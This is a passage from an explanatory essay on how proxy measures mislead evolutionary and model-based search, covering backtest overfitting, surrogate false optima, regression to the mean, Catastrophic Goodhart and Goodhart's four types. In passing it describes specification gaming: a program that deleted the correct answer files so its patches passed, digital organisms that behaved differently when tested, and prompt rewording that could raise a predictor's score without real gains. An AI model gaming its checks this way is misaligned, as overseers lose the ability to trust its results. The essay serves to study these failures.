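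The rules had detected a real pattern, though. Returns were usually higher and steadier on days when the rules held stocks than on days when they didn't. Allen and Karjalainen attribute most of this to a known tendency for returns on nearby days to be related. The pattern was apparently too weak to make up for trading costs and time spent out of a rising market.

Evolved rules have done better with currencies. In *Is Technical Analysis in the Foreign Exchange Market Profitable?*, Neely, Weller and Dittmar (1997) found that their rules earned excess returns on new data for all six exchange rates tested. Rules evolved for the dollar and the German mark also improved results in all but one of the other markets. This is hard to explain as overfitting, since the search hadn't used data from those markets to select the rules.

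### How many rules can a search try?

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how easily a worthless strategy can look good in a backtest. They measured performance with the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much its returns vary. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but luck can make the measured one much higher.

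If a researcher tries ten worthless strategies on one year of data, the best will have a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.57 on average. More data helps only a little. With five years of data, 45 tries are enough for the best worthless strategy to reach a ratio of 1 on average.

Each of Allen and Karjalainen's searches could score up to 25,500 rules on its five years of training data. If the rules were independent and worthless, keeping the best rule's expected Sharpe ratio down to 1 would take about 17 years of data, by Bailey and colleagues' formula. Evolved rules share ancestors and often behave alike, so the number of independent tries is smaller, but it is hard to know by how much.

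In another example, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices at random and searched for the best day of the month to trade. They also varied the holding period and the limit on losses, which gave 8,800 possible rules. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the probability that its true ratio was below zero was less than 1% according to a statistical test. The test was misleading because it didn't account for the other rules they had tried.

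In some markets, selecting the best past performer can be worse than choosing at random. If a strategy's gains tend to return to a long-run level, it is likely to do badly after an unusually good run. When Bailey and colleagues simulated such strategies, those with the highest Sharpe ratios in the first half of the data tended to have the lowest in the second half.

### Trading signals from language models

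Several newer systems use language models to invent trading signals, formulas that predict which assets will rise or fall. *EvoQuantLab* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared its system with four others, all using the same language model. It tested the signals on prices from after the development period, with simulated trading costs.

All five systems made money on American and Chinese stocks over about three and a half months in 2026. EvoQuantLab did best in both markets, with a return of 6.2% on American stocks. Its annualised return of 21.3% is what it would earn if it kept up that pace for a year, but the test was too short to show that it could.

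The results for hourly cryptocurrency trading were less consistent. The signals that correlated best with the next hour's returns came from a system called RD-Agent, but trading on them lost money. The most profitable signals had a lower correlation, so a search that selected on correlation alone would have picked the wrong system. A forecast can be slightly better than chance and still cost more to trade on than it earns.

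Selected signals can score much higher than the full set of candidates. In *VST* (2026), the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios had a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71, compared with −0.23 for all 852. *VST* warns that the 0.71 is inflated because it comes from the best of so many candidates.

Gains are more likely to hold on new data when the score is less noisy. *MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to evolve a Bitcoin trading program, then tested it on nine months of separate data. Improvements to how the program placed orders and decided how much to hold mostly lasted, because they had large, direct effects on profit. Improvements to its price forecasts partly overfitted, because real patterns in prices are faint and easy to confuse with luck. Evolving the forecasts and the trading code together gave the best test result, but also the largest drop in profit from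 the selection data to the test data.

A language model could have memorised past prices during training, so separate test data may not be new to it. *Evolutionary Factor Searching for Sparse Portfolio Optimization Using Large Language Models* (2025) therefore includes a test on prices from 2025 onwards, which are later than its models' training data.

Another check is to run the same search on noise. Yang and colleagues run searches of equal size on shuffled data and compare their best scores with the real search's best score. If four of 99 shuffled searches do at least as well as the real one, the estimated probability of getting a score that good by luck is (1 + 4)/(1 + 99), or 5%.

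### When past use is a good guide

Even a real pattern can disappear. *AlphaCrafter* (2026) tracked trading signals from several systems over four half-year periods, starting in January 2024, and found that those from RD-Agent became less predictive in the later periods. *EverMine* (2026) cites earlier research showing that published signals often lost predictive power on new data and after publication. Some of those signals may have fit the original data by chance, while others may have worked until too many traders used them. An overfitted signal should fail immediately on new data, whereas a real one should fade gradually as other traders copy it.

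Records of past use are a better proxy for fitness when conditions are stable, the records cover a variety of past choices, and the new candidates are similar to ones already used. Suppose a company has 50 robots carrying tools around building sites, and has assigned them different gaits at random for a year. Its records would be a good basis for choosing between small variations on those gaits for a similar site. They would be much less useful if the next site were icy, if every robot had used the same gait, or if the search had produced a robot that hops.

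Selection can gradually make the records less useful. If the company gives every robot the gait with the best record, it stops collecting evidence about the alternatives. New generations of gaits may also become less like those the robots have used. The company could keep a few robots on randomly chosen gaits, including new ones, but it would have to accept some slow deliveries and perhaps some falls.

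## When does a learned predictor of fitness mislead the search?

A surrogate model can score a gait that none of a company's robots has used, based on the company's recorded results for the gaits most like it. But if none of those gaits resembles it closely, the score may be badly wrong.

### Building a surrogate

The team first measures the true fitness of some candidates, for example by testing 100 gaits on the robot. It then fits a model to the results, usually a formula or a neural network that takes a gait's twelve numbers and predicts how far the robot will walk. The search can then use the model to score a new gait in a fraction of a second.

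*A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) describes the main kinds of model. The most common polynomial has a constant, a term for each input, and a term for each square or product of two inputs. With n inputs, there are (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, and the team needs at least that many evaluated candidates to fit them. A gait with twelve numbers needs at least 91 candidates, which is feasible on a real robot.

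The number of evaluations needed to train a predictor grows quickly with the number of parameters. Jin and Rasheed (2005), in *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, give the example of an aerodynamic shape with 46 parameters, which would need 1,128 evaluations. Jin mentions three-dimensional airflow simulations that take over ten hours each, so one computer would need more than 15 months to run 1,128 of them.

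Kriging combines an overall trend with local corrections based on nearby measurements, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Neural networks can fit more complicated patterns, but they too need examples. Jin considers it very difficult to build a model that is correct everywhere when there are many inputs and few samples.

### A false optimum in one dimension

Suppose the team fixes eleven of the twelve numbers and varies only how far the legs swing. The robot walks 4 metres with a swing of 10 degrees, 7 metres with 20 degrees and 9 metres with 30 degrees. This parabola passes exactly through all three points, where s is the swing in tens of degrees:

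predicted distance = 4.5s − 0.5s²

The curve peaks at 45 degrees, where it predicts 10.1 metres. But suppose the robot's legs collide whenever they swing more than 32 degrees, so at 45 degrees the robot trips after 2 metres. The model fits its data perfectly, but its best predicted gait performs badly. Jin calls this a false optimum, meaning an optimum of the model that is not an optimum of the real fitness function.

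Another measurement may not remove the false optimum. Say the team tries 60 degrees, where the robot falls over immediately, and fits a cubic curve through all four points. The predicted best swing moves to about 36 degrees, with a predicted distance of 9.3 metres. The legs would still collide there, but it now lies between two measured points.

Search tends to move towards regions with little data because the model's errors are larger there. The model overestimates some candidates and underestimates others, but selection keeps those with high predictions. For example, a search might choose between 100 gaits similar to ones already tested, which all cover 9 metres, and 100 unfamiliar gaits, which all cover 5 metres. The model's typical error is 0.1 metres for the first group and 3 metres for the second. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest prediction will be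 about 9.25 metres on average in the first group and 12.5 in the second, so the search will usually select an unfamiliar gait.

Searching beyond the data also makes sense, because the goal is to find something better than the team has already measured.

### When evolution follows the wrong model

Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) tested evolutionary search with an approximate fitness function on two benchmark problems. The search converged on the wrong answer if the approximation had false optima.

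Occasional checks against the real fitness function may not stop a learned predictor from misleading the search. *Approximate fitness functions*, a patent application (Jin and Sendhoff, 2002), describes an earlier experiment on NK landscapes, which are artificial problems that become more rugged as the effect of each gene depends on more of the others. A neural network predicted fitness, and every 50 generations the program evaluated the fittest candidate with the real fitness function. It then replaced the lowest-fitness example in the training data with the result and retrained the network.

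On complex landscapes, the network still misled the search. Fifty generations is long enough for the descendants of one overrated candidate to take over a population. Replacing the worst example each time may also have made things worse, because it gradually removed the examples of poor candidates that the network could learn from.

### Which prediction errors matter?

A surrogate with a small average error can still mislead the search, because the average gives every candidate equal weight, while selection depends mostly on the candidates near the top. A surrogate with a large average error can still be useful. For example, a simulator that adds 10 metres to every distance can still select the right gaits, because the constant offset does not change their ranking.

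Suppose 100 gaits cover between 2 and 11 metres. A model predicts 99 of these distances exactly but predicts 12 metres for the worst gait, which covers only 2. The model's average error is just 0.1 metres, yet a search that selects the gait with the highest prediction would choose the worst one.

Rank correlation can miss this problem too. Despite its mistake, the model's ranking has a correlation of 0.94 with the true one.

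The mistake would do little harm in a generation that keeps the best 50 gaits, because the other 49 choices would be right. It would do much more harm if the team built only the top gait. The mistake could also grow over several generations, since the model would probably overrate the bad gait's offspring too.

### Optimising from a fixed dataset

Sometimes a team must choose a final design using only old results, before it can test anything new. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) investigated whether prediction error is a useful measure of a surrogate in this situation.

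One study trained surrogates with five methods, eight times each. The tasks included designing a four-legged robot and finding a short DNA sequence that a particular protein would bind to. The researchers kept some high-scoring designs out of the training data and measured each surrogate's error on them. An optimiser then changed designs step by step to raise the surrogate's predicted score, and the researchers compared the true quality of the results.

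Prediction error was a poor guide to which models would produce the best designs. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the final quality of its designs was only 0.23 for the robot and −0.24 for the DNA.

Tan and colleagues then tried another measure. For every possible k, they calculated the share of a model's k highest-rated designs that belonged to the true top k, then averaged these shares. The correlation with final quality rose to 0.64 for the robot and 0.52 for the DNA. Over five tasks, this correlation was on average 0.36 higher than the one for prediction error.

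A team with a fixed dataset could run a similar check by leaving its best designs out of the training data. This would test how well the model ranks designs slightly better than its training examples, but the optimiser might search much further beyond those examples.

The researchers also trained models to rank designs instead of predicting their scores. This method outperformed 20 existing methods across a range of tasks. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. A model trained to minimise squared error uses much of its capacity to fit poor designs that nobody would choose. The guaranteed upper limit on its ranking error also rises as the scores of good and bad designs get closer, quadrupling when the gap between them halves.

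The theory favours training on rankings only under certain conditions, including that new designs are not too different from the data. Ranking cannot make up for missing data. In the swinging-legs example, for instance, the parabola ranked all three measured gaits correctly but still led the search to 45 degrees.

### Predicting how teams of AI agents will perform

Surrogates can also score agentic workflows, in which several language-model agents share a task. One agent might write a program while another tests it. Evaluating a workflow takes a lot of computation because every agent has to run on many problems.

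*GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict whether a workflow will solve a problem without running the workflow. The predictor takes the connections between the agents, the prompt that gives each agent its role, and the text of the problem. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers. A graph neural network then adjusts each agent's numbers according to the agents that send it information, and combines them into a summary of the workflow. A final network uses this summary and the problem to predict success or failure.

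The training and test data come from 600,000 pairs, each combining a workflow with a problem in coding, mathematics or reasoning. The researchers took the workflows from two existing systems that search for good ones. They removed problems with success rates above 90% or below 10%, since these are too easy to predict. They ran each remaining pair three times with the language model GPT-4o-mini to make the labels more stable, which implies about 1.8 million runs. A predictor with this much training data would save money only if people used it for many searches.

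Zhang and colleagues measure how often the predictor is right and how closely its ranking of workflows matches the real one. They conclude that graph neural networks are effective enough to help a search but need to generalise better between domains.

In *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows*, Trirat, Jeong and Hwang (2025) try to reduce the need for labelled data. Their predictor also reads the workflow's code, and it learns from unlabelled workflows before training on a smaller set of real results. Averaged over three domains, it improved accuracy by up to 6.90% and the ranking measure by up to 5.87% compared with earlier predictors. These gains are in prediction, and they don't show how much the predictor would help a search find better workflows.

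Such a search can go wrong in at least two ways. The labels describe how workflows perform with one language model, so a workflow that compensates for that model's weaknesses may be of little use with a stronger one. The predictor also reads prompts without running them, so a search that rewrites prompts might find wording that raises the predicted score without improving performance. The same can happen with tool descriptions, although a prompt at least affects what an agent does.

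### A small model in place of a large one

A surrogate can be a real measurement of a different model from the one that matters, rather than a prediction from a candidate's description or code. For example, Nian and colleagues scored search-engine programs with a tiny language model instead of the full-sized one.

The researchers let the search change different parts of the system and then trained the large model with the best program from each search. The scores show how often the right document was in the first 100 results:

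| What evolved | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original system) | 52.3% | 85.8% |
| Document codes | 61.5% | 87.4% |
| Handling of duplicate codes | 52.7% | 85.7% |
| Codes and duplicates together | 64.4% | 90.6% |
| Training objective | 53.8% | 84.5% |
| Whole system | 62.9% | 76.1% |

When the search changed the codes, the gains carried over to the large model but shrank. Evolving the codes alone added 9.2 percentage points with the small model and 1.6 with the large one. Evolving both the codes and the handling of duplicates added 12.1 points with the small model and 4.8 with the large one.

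The small model also ranked the searches wrongly. With the small model, the program from the whole-system search scored better than the one that changed only the codes, but with the large model it scored 11 points worse. Among the five programs with altered training objectives, the rank correlation between scores from the two models was −0.80, although five programs are too few for a reliable figure.

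The method also worked on two other datasets when the search changed only the codes or the handling of duplicates. The large model's score rose from 79.7% to 82.6% on web search questions and by about 1.7 points on product searches from an online shop.

### Why pooled results can look better

A correlation can also be misleading if it combines results from different tasks. *EvoDuet* (Jeong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to improve programs with the help of web documents. The model reads each document and predicts the score of a program based on it. EvoDuet gives the most promising documents to the model that writes the next program, then runs that program to get its real score.

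Across 4,324 retrievals on 21 tasks, the predicted and real scores had a rank correlation of 0.86. Within individual tasks, the correlation was always positive, but its median was only 0.74.

The probable reason is that the pooled figure also measures how well the predictor separates easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose three programs for an easy task have true scores of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, and three for a hard task have 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33. If a predictor reverses the order within each task but rates every program for the easy task above every program for the hard one, its rank correlation is −1 within each task but 0.54 across all six programs. A search using this predictor on either task would always pick the worst program.

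Jeong and colleagues put the scores from different tasks on a common scale from 0 to 1. This removes differences in units, but programs for one task may still score mostly near 1 while those for another score mostly near 0. The pooled figure also gives more weight to tasks with more retrievals, while the median counts every task once.

Even the correlation of 0.74 may overstate the predictor's usefulness. The predictor is given the current program's real score, and a revised program will often score about the same. Predicting no change could therefore produce a strong correlation without helping to choose between documents.

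A better test is whether the new program beats the old one. It did so 67.1% of the time when EvoDuet found a document with a predicted score above the current program's, 52.1% when the model worked without documents, and 38.3% when EvoDuet searched but found nothing promising. The predictions therefore contained useful information, although the model may also have been more likely to search when it was stuck.

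Promising documents turned up in 63.5% of searches. Across all searches, the new program was therefore better about 57% of the time, only 5 percentage points more often than without documents.

Bad predictions did limited damage because EvoDuet evaluated every program it produced. In 29 of 82 runs, a document that was supposed to help led to a much worse program, but the failure showed in the program's real score. Jin mentions a similar idea of using a surrogate to guide mutation and recombination rather than to score candidates. Researchers believe this use is less likely to mislead the search, but it may not save many evaluations.

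### How much can a surrogate save?

Surrogates can be very useful even when they make many mistakes. In *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025) tested this with an artificial surrogate whose accuracy they could control. Each time the search compared two candidates, the program determined which was better, then reversed the answer with a chosen probability. An accuracy of 0.5 was equivalent to choosing at random.

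Each search could use 2,000 real evaluations, not counting those inside the artificial surrogate. In the version that relied most on the surrogate, the search ran 30 generations on predictions alone, ran a real evaluation of the best candidate, then repeated this. When the surrogate's predictions were coin tosses, this version did worse than an ordinary search on five of six test functions with 30 variables. With an accuracy of 0.6 or more, it did much better than the ordinary search. Raising the accuracy above 0.8 made little difference.

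Such an inaccurate surrogate could still work because it allowed many more generations. With a population of 40 and 150 evaluations used for the initial sample, the ordinary search could run only about 46 generations, while the surrogate-based search could run about 55,500. Over that many generations, even a slight preference for better candidates has a large effect.

Real surrogates probably need to be more accurate than this. The artificial one made its mistakes at random, so a bad candidate that won one comparison could easily lose the next. A model with a false optimum will rank the same bad candidates too highly every time. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that a real model's accuracy varies across the search space, which their experiment left out.

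That experiment compared the quality of results for the same number of evaluations. Researchers less often measure how many evaluations are saved in reaching results of the same quality. Jin and Rasheed report one such test on the Ackley function, a standard problem with many local optima. Each generation had 12 new candidates, and about half of them needed a real evaluation for the search to converge correctly. This roughly halves the number of real evaluations per generation, but the total saving would be smaller if the search needed more generations.

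More recently, EvoDuet slightly exceeded the best previous result on a task of removing noise from genetic data. The run cost $38, compared with an estimated $265 for the earlier system. The systems differ in many ways, so the predictor may account for only part of the saving. The $38 also covers only that run, which was one of EvoDuet's best.

For the search engine, evaluating 100 candidates takes 33 hours with the small model and 500 with the large one, but the 33 hours don't include checking that the two models rank programs similarly. Training the large model on the 21 programs in that check, at five hours each, would add 105 hours, for a total of 138. For 1,000 candidates, the total would be 438 hours instead of 5,000, provided the small model still ranked the later programs correctly. Nian and colleagues did not run a search with the large model, so nobody knows whether it would have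 found better programs.

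## Why does selection widen the gap between score and performance?

An evaluator that takes little compute lets a search compare more candidates, which usually raises the winning score. Part of that increase is error, because a candidate can come first either because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one that the evaluator badly overrates.

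### Regression to the mean

Suppose true fitness and proxy fitness are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.6, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average. If a program draws 100 candidates at random and picks the one with the highest proxy score, that score will average about 2.5, but the candidate's true fitness will average only about 1.5.

The drop is an example of regression to the mean. Students who get the top marks in one exam usually do a little less well in the next, because some of them were lucky. In standard units, the expected true fitness is the score multiplied by the correlation:

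expected true fitness = 0.6 × proxy score

We can derive this by treating each score as the sum of the candidate's true fitness and an independent error. A correlation of 0.6 means true fitness accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of the variance in the scores, and error accounts for the other 64%. On average, a high score divides in the same proportions, so a score of 2.5 consists of 0.9 from true fitness and 1.6 from error. One standard deviation of true fitness is 0.6 on this scale, so 0.9 is 1.5 standard deviations above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a more general version in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

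With 10,000 candidates instead of 100, the winner scores about 3.9 and has a true fitness of about 2.3. The gap has grown from 1.0 to 1.5, but true fitness has also risen, from 1.5 to 2.3. If this model is right, a widening gap is no reason to stop searching, because the winner's true fitness keeps rising too.

The forecast is easy to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, suggests that Bayes' rule can deal with this kind of error. Here, that means multiplying every score by 0.6. The correction makes the forecast right on average, but it leaves the ranking unchanged, so the search still picks the same candidate.

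The ranking can change if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one robot scores 2.5 in a brief trial whose results correlate at 0.6 with true fitness, and another scores 2.0 in a longer trial whose results correlate at 0.9. Their expected true fitnesses are 1.5 and 1.8, so the robot with the lower score is the better choice.

### Why the leaders are hard to rank

A proxy that ranks the whole population well can still rank the best candidates badly. If the correlation between proxy score and true fitness is 0.6 across the population, it falls to about 0.3 when a program keeps only the top 10% by proxy score, and to about 0.23 when it keeps only the top 1%.

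The candidates in the top 10% all have similar scores. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 1 in the whole population. But the part of true fitness that the score cannot predict varies as much as before, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If ρ is the original correlation and s is the standard deviation of the selected candidates' scores, the new correlation is:

correlation among the selected = ρs / √(ρ²s² + 1 − ρ²)

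With ρ = 0.6 and s = 0.41, this gives 0.25/0.84, or about 0.3.

If the program picks two candidates at random from the whole population, the one with the higher score performs better about 70% of the time. For two candidates from the top 10%, the figure is a little under 60%, not much better than chance. Similarly, height is useful for predicting which of two members of the public is better at basketball, but much less useful for predicting which of a team's tall players is best.

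Even a proxy that has a correlation of 0.9 with performance in the whole population has a correlation of only about 0.65 among the top-scoring 10%. A team that checks its proxy on randomly chosen candidates will therefore overestimate how well the proxy separates the finalists. It would learn more by fully testing some of the highest-scoring candidates.

### When more selection makes things worse

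In the normal model, a higher score always means a higher expected true fitness. This depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 contains an exploit that gives it a score of 10, though its true fitness is only average, and the others follow the normal model. The program again picks the highest score.

| Candidates compared | Chance of at least one exploit | Winner's true fitness, no exploits possible | Winner's true fitness, exploits possible |
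|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Comparing more candidates improves the winner's performance until the pool is likely to contain a candidate that exploits the proxy. With 10,000 candidates, the winning score is higher than in smaller pools, but the winner performs no better on average than a candidate picked at random.

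Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They mainly study language model training, but two of their theorems apply to any search that keeps every candidate scoring above a threshold. They assume that the score is true fitness plus an independent error, and work out what happens as the threshold rises.

The effect of stronger selection on true fitness depends on the tails of the error and true fitness distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. If large errors become rare fast enough, as they do in a normal distribution, and true fitness has no upper limit, the survivors' average true fitness keeps rising as selection gets stronger. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed and true fitness has a sufficiently lighter tail, the survivors'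 average true fitness eventually falls back to the population average.

As a rough illustration, suppose true fitness follows a standard normal distribution and the error is a positive number x with probability density proportional to 1/(1 + x)³. A candidate with a total score of 3 most likely has a true fitness of about 1. At a score of 6, the most likely true fitness is about 0.5, and at 20 it is about 0.1. A true fitness of 20 is practically impossible, while an error of 20 is only unusual, so almost any candidate that scores 20 has that score mainly because of error.

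*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that selection does little harm when the score's errors are normally distributed. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

Nobody in this literature has measured the tails of the error distribution in evolutionary search, but some evaluators seem more prone to extreme errors than others. A simulator that creates free energy can give a creature an almost unlimited speed, while a test suite cannot make an error of that size because its score has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues point out that a limit on the score prevents the worst outcome in their theory. A good outcome still isn't guaranteed, since many candidates may tie at the maximum, as GenProg's mostly incorrect patches did.

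Normally distributed errors can also widen the gap if they are larger for bad candidates than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies language models that write several answers to a problem, which a second model scores to pick one. Picking from more answers helps only if correct answers are more common than incorrect ones at very high scores.

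Suppose half the answers are correct and scores are normally distributed within each group. Correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 1, 62% are correct. That share falls to 50% above 2 and 6% above 4. Correct answers score higher on average, but most of the highest scores go to incorrect ones. A surrogate has the same weakness when unfamiliar gaits are worse on average and it scores them less accurately.

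The true fitness of selected candidates can even fall below the population average if raising their scores uses resources they need for the real task. For example, a controller limited to 100 instructions has only 40 left for walking if it uses 60 to exploit a fault in the simulator.

### How one exploit takes over

The calculations so far involve a single choice from a pool of unrelated candidates. In an evolutionary search, the winners have offspring, so one overrated candidate can become the ancestor of the whole population.

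Suppose the program fills each place in the next generation by picking two candidates at random and copying the one with the higher score. This is called two-way tournament selection. An exploit with the top score fails to get a place only if neither of the two candidates has it. If a share p of the population has the exploit, the share without it in the next generation is (1 − p)², and after g generations it is:

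share without the exploit = (1 − p)^(2^g)

If the exploit starts in 1% of the population and there is no mutation, its share roughly doubles each generation at first. It reaches 15% after four generations and 47% after six. After nine, only about 0.6% of the population (0.99⁵¹²) still lacks it.

An exploit can disappear by chance while it is still rare. In a population of 100, an exploit with a 1% share is a single candidate, and there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 tournaments includes it. Many programs remove this risk by always copying the highest-scoring candidate into the next generation, whether it is an exploit or a genuine solution.

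Researchers use similar calculations to compare selection methods. Günter Rudolph defines the takeover time as the expected number of rounds of selection before copies of the best individual fill the population, starting from one copy. The idea comes from Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*. Larger tournaments select more strongly, as Miller and Goldberg explain in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*. With four candidates in each tournament, the exploit would make up more than 99% of the population after five generations instead of nine.

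In a tournament, an exploit's winning margin makes no difference, but it matters when the chance of reproducing is proportional to the score. Under proportional selection, an exploit that scores 100 times as much as everything else would go from 1% of the population to 50% in one generation and 99% in two. If it scored only 10% more, it would need 97 generations to reach 99%. Compared with proportional selection, tournaments therefore slow the spread of an exploit with a very large advantage but speed up one with a small advantage, which may be harder to notice.

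### What inheritance adds

Unlike errors caused by luck, exploits can be inherited. If a robot walks unusually far because it happened to start in a favorable position, its offspring will not inherit that luck, and the robot will probably score lower if tested again. If it walks far because of a fault in the simulator, its offspring can inherit whatever triggers the fault and score well in every test.

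Inheritance also lets a search find exploits that would almost never turn up by chance. Suppose an exploit needs three separate changes to the genotype, each of which occurs in one candidate in 100. A program that draws unrelated candidates would have to try about a million to find one with all three changes. But if each change raises the score a little, evolution can find the first, spread it through the population, and then find the next. With a population of 100 and about ten generations for each change, it would need roughly 3,000 evaluations.

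The same process makes evolution useful, because good designs also build up through small improvements. In the normal model, suppose the program keeps the best half of the population in each generation, offspring fully inherit their parents' average score, and mutation keeps the population equally varied. The average score then rises by about 0.8 standard deviations per generation and average true fitness by about 0.5. After ten generations, the score has risen by about 8 standard deviations and true fitness by about 4.8.

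Among unrelated candidates drawn at random, about one in 1.6 quadrillion would score 8 or higher. With a population of 100, the ten generations would reach that score in around 1,000 evaluations. These numbers are too optimistic, because a real search would run out of variation or reach some physical limit. Even so, breeding can quickly take a search beyond any candidate on which people have checked the proxy. The correlation of 0.6 came from the original population and may not hold eight standard deviations away.

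Fixing the evaluator after an exploit has spread through the population may not be enough to rescue the search. By then, nearly every candidate descends from a design that used the exploit, and the legitimate designs it outscored are gone. The team may have to start again or go back to a saved copy of an earlier generation.

### Goodhart's law and its four types

This problem is best known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The usual version today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, that wording comes from Strathern's 1997 critique of auditing in universities, and the law's name comes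 from a 1996 essay by Hoskin.

Both versions are too strong for the normal model, where the proxy overstates performance more under selection but always remains useful. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways a measure can fail and mentions evolution as one form of selection its analysis covers.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The normal model is the standard example. Backtests of worthless trading strategies are another, because the best of ten looks good only through luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this type unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact.

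Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches unusual cases in which the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. This happens either because the measure was always too simple or because conditions are different at the extremes. The robot whose legs collide when they swing too far illustrates both causes, because a parabola was too simple to predict a sudden fall. The carbon search is another example, since the physicists' model worked for ordinary arrangements of atoms but not for atoms piled on one point. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they can start abruptly.

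Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a measure changes what it means. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of using a model of wind speed to choose a site for windmills, which will themselves slow the wind. In Digital Ecosystems, the network copies services that people have used, so a service's use comes to depend partly on how widely the network has spread it. A trading signal that fades when enough traders follow it is another example.

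The GenProg candidate that deleted the correct answers is harder to classify. The deletion resembles a teacher changing students' grades, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. But in their causal cases, the person who relies on the measure also interferes with it. The developers who relied on GenProg's score did not touch the answer files, and the program that deleted them had no purpose in doing so.

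Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from the searcher's. An example would be a company that exaggerates what its service can do because it knows a search will use the description. Some of the overclaims in MCP tools may be of this kind, but the audit compared descriptions with code, so it could not establish motives. Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped copying themselves when tested, look adversarial but don't fit the category well because they had no goals.

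John and colleagues think the distinction between the causal and adversarial types matters less than it seems. In both, something changes the measure or the goal in the real world, and the types differ mainly in who or what makes the change. On that view, it matters little that the deleted files and the digital organisms fall between the two types.

Some measures are poor before anyone selects on them. In a reply to their critics, John and colleagues call this open proxy failure, and they call it closed proxy failure when selection itself makes a measure worse. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests. This is an open failure, because no search had selected those patches for their test results. Selecting harder on a poor but stable measure may still help, while in a closed failure it tends to make matters worse.

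### Is proxy failure universal?

John and colleagues argue that Goodhart's law and similar ideas from education, management and biology describe a single process. They open with the example of Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial government paid people for every rat's tail they handed in. Residents cut off the tails and left some rats alive, perhaps so they would breed. Others farmed rats for the money and released them when the payments ended.

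In their general account, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. The agents can be people, companies, animals or computer programs, and they don't need to have intentions. Whenever the proxy is imperfect, the rewards create a pressure that pushes it further from the goal. This happens only if the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy without serving the goal.

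Competition between companies counters this pressure by limiting how bad their measures can get, since a company that rewards its staff for the wrong things may go bankrupt. John and colleagues expect the worst failures where nothing selects among the regulators.

Evolutionary search has a similar limit. Candidates compete with each other, but the evaluator usually has no competitors and stays in place until a person notices something is wrong.

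John and colleagues' account has two weaknesses. They predict that more complex systems offer more ways to raise a proxy without serving the goal, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously. Their idea of a pressure that may or may not produce a failure is difficult to refute, because when a proxy keeps working, other forces could have counteracted the pressure.

The strongest disagreement is about biology. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, so the young must race to reach one. John and colleagues treat speed in this race as the mother's proxy for quality. The young are born with unusually strong forearms, and the rest of the body may be less developed as a result. Peahens similarly choose mates by their tails, but a large tail may be a poor indicator of a male's health.

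In a commentary published with the article, the biologist Peter Nonacs denies that either case is a failure. He argues that an evolutionary account should count grandchildren, and that a male's large tail predicts them because a peahen that chooses him will have sons that attract many mates. He also argues that winning a teat is useless to a marsupial that dies before it can reproduce, so selection should already have produced the best balance between strong forearms and later survival.

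John and colleagues reply that the answer depends on whose goal is meant. A large tail can help each male find a mate while making the population as a whole worse off. If peafowl on a neighbouring island never developed a preference for large tails, they would waste less energy on them and might do better on average.

Another critic, the philosopher Tuomas Pernu, asks who decides what counts as a goal. He describes natural selection as the most general controller and says it cannot be subject to proxy failure because it does not compete with anything. Jonathan Bartlett objects that the article gives no objective method for identifying goals in nature. He also thinks the article confuses natural selection, which eliminates whatever fails, with the deliberate choice of a means to an end.

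These objections are persuasive for natural selection as a whole, because no separate score stands in for reproduction. A signal can mislead an animal choosing a mate, but whether this counts as a failure still depends on the level at which one sets the goal.

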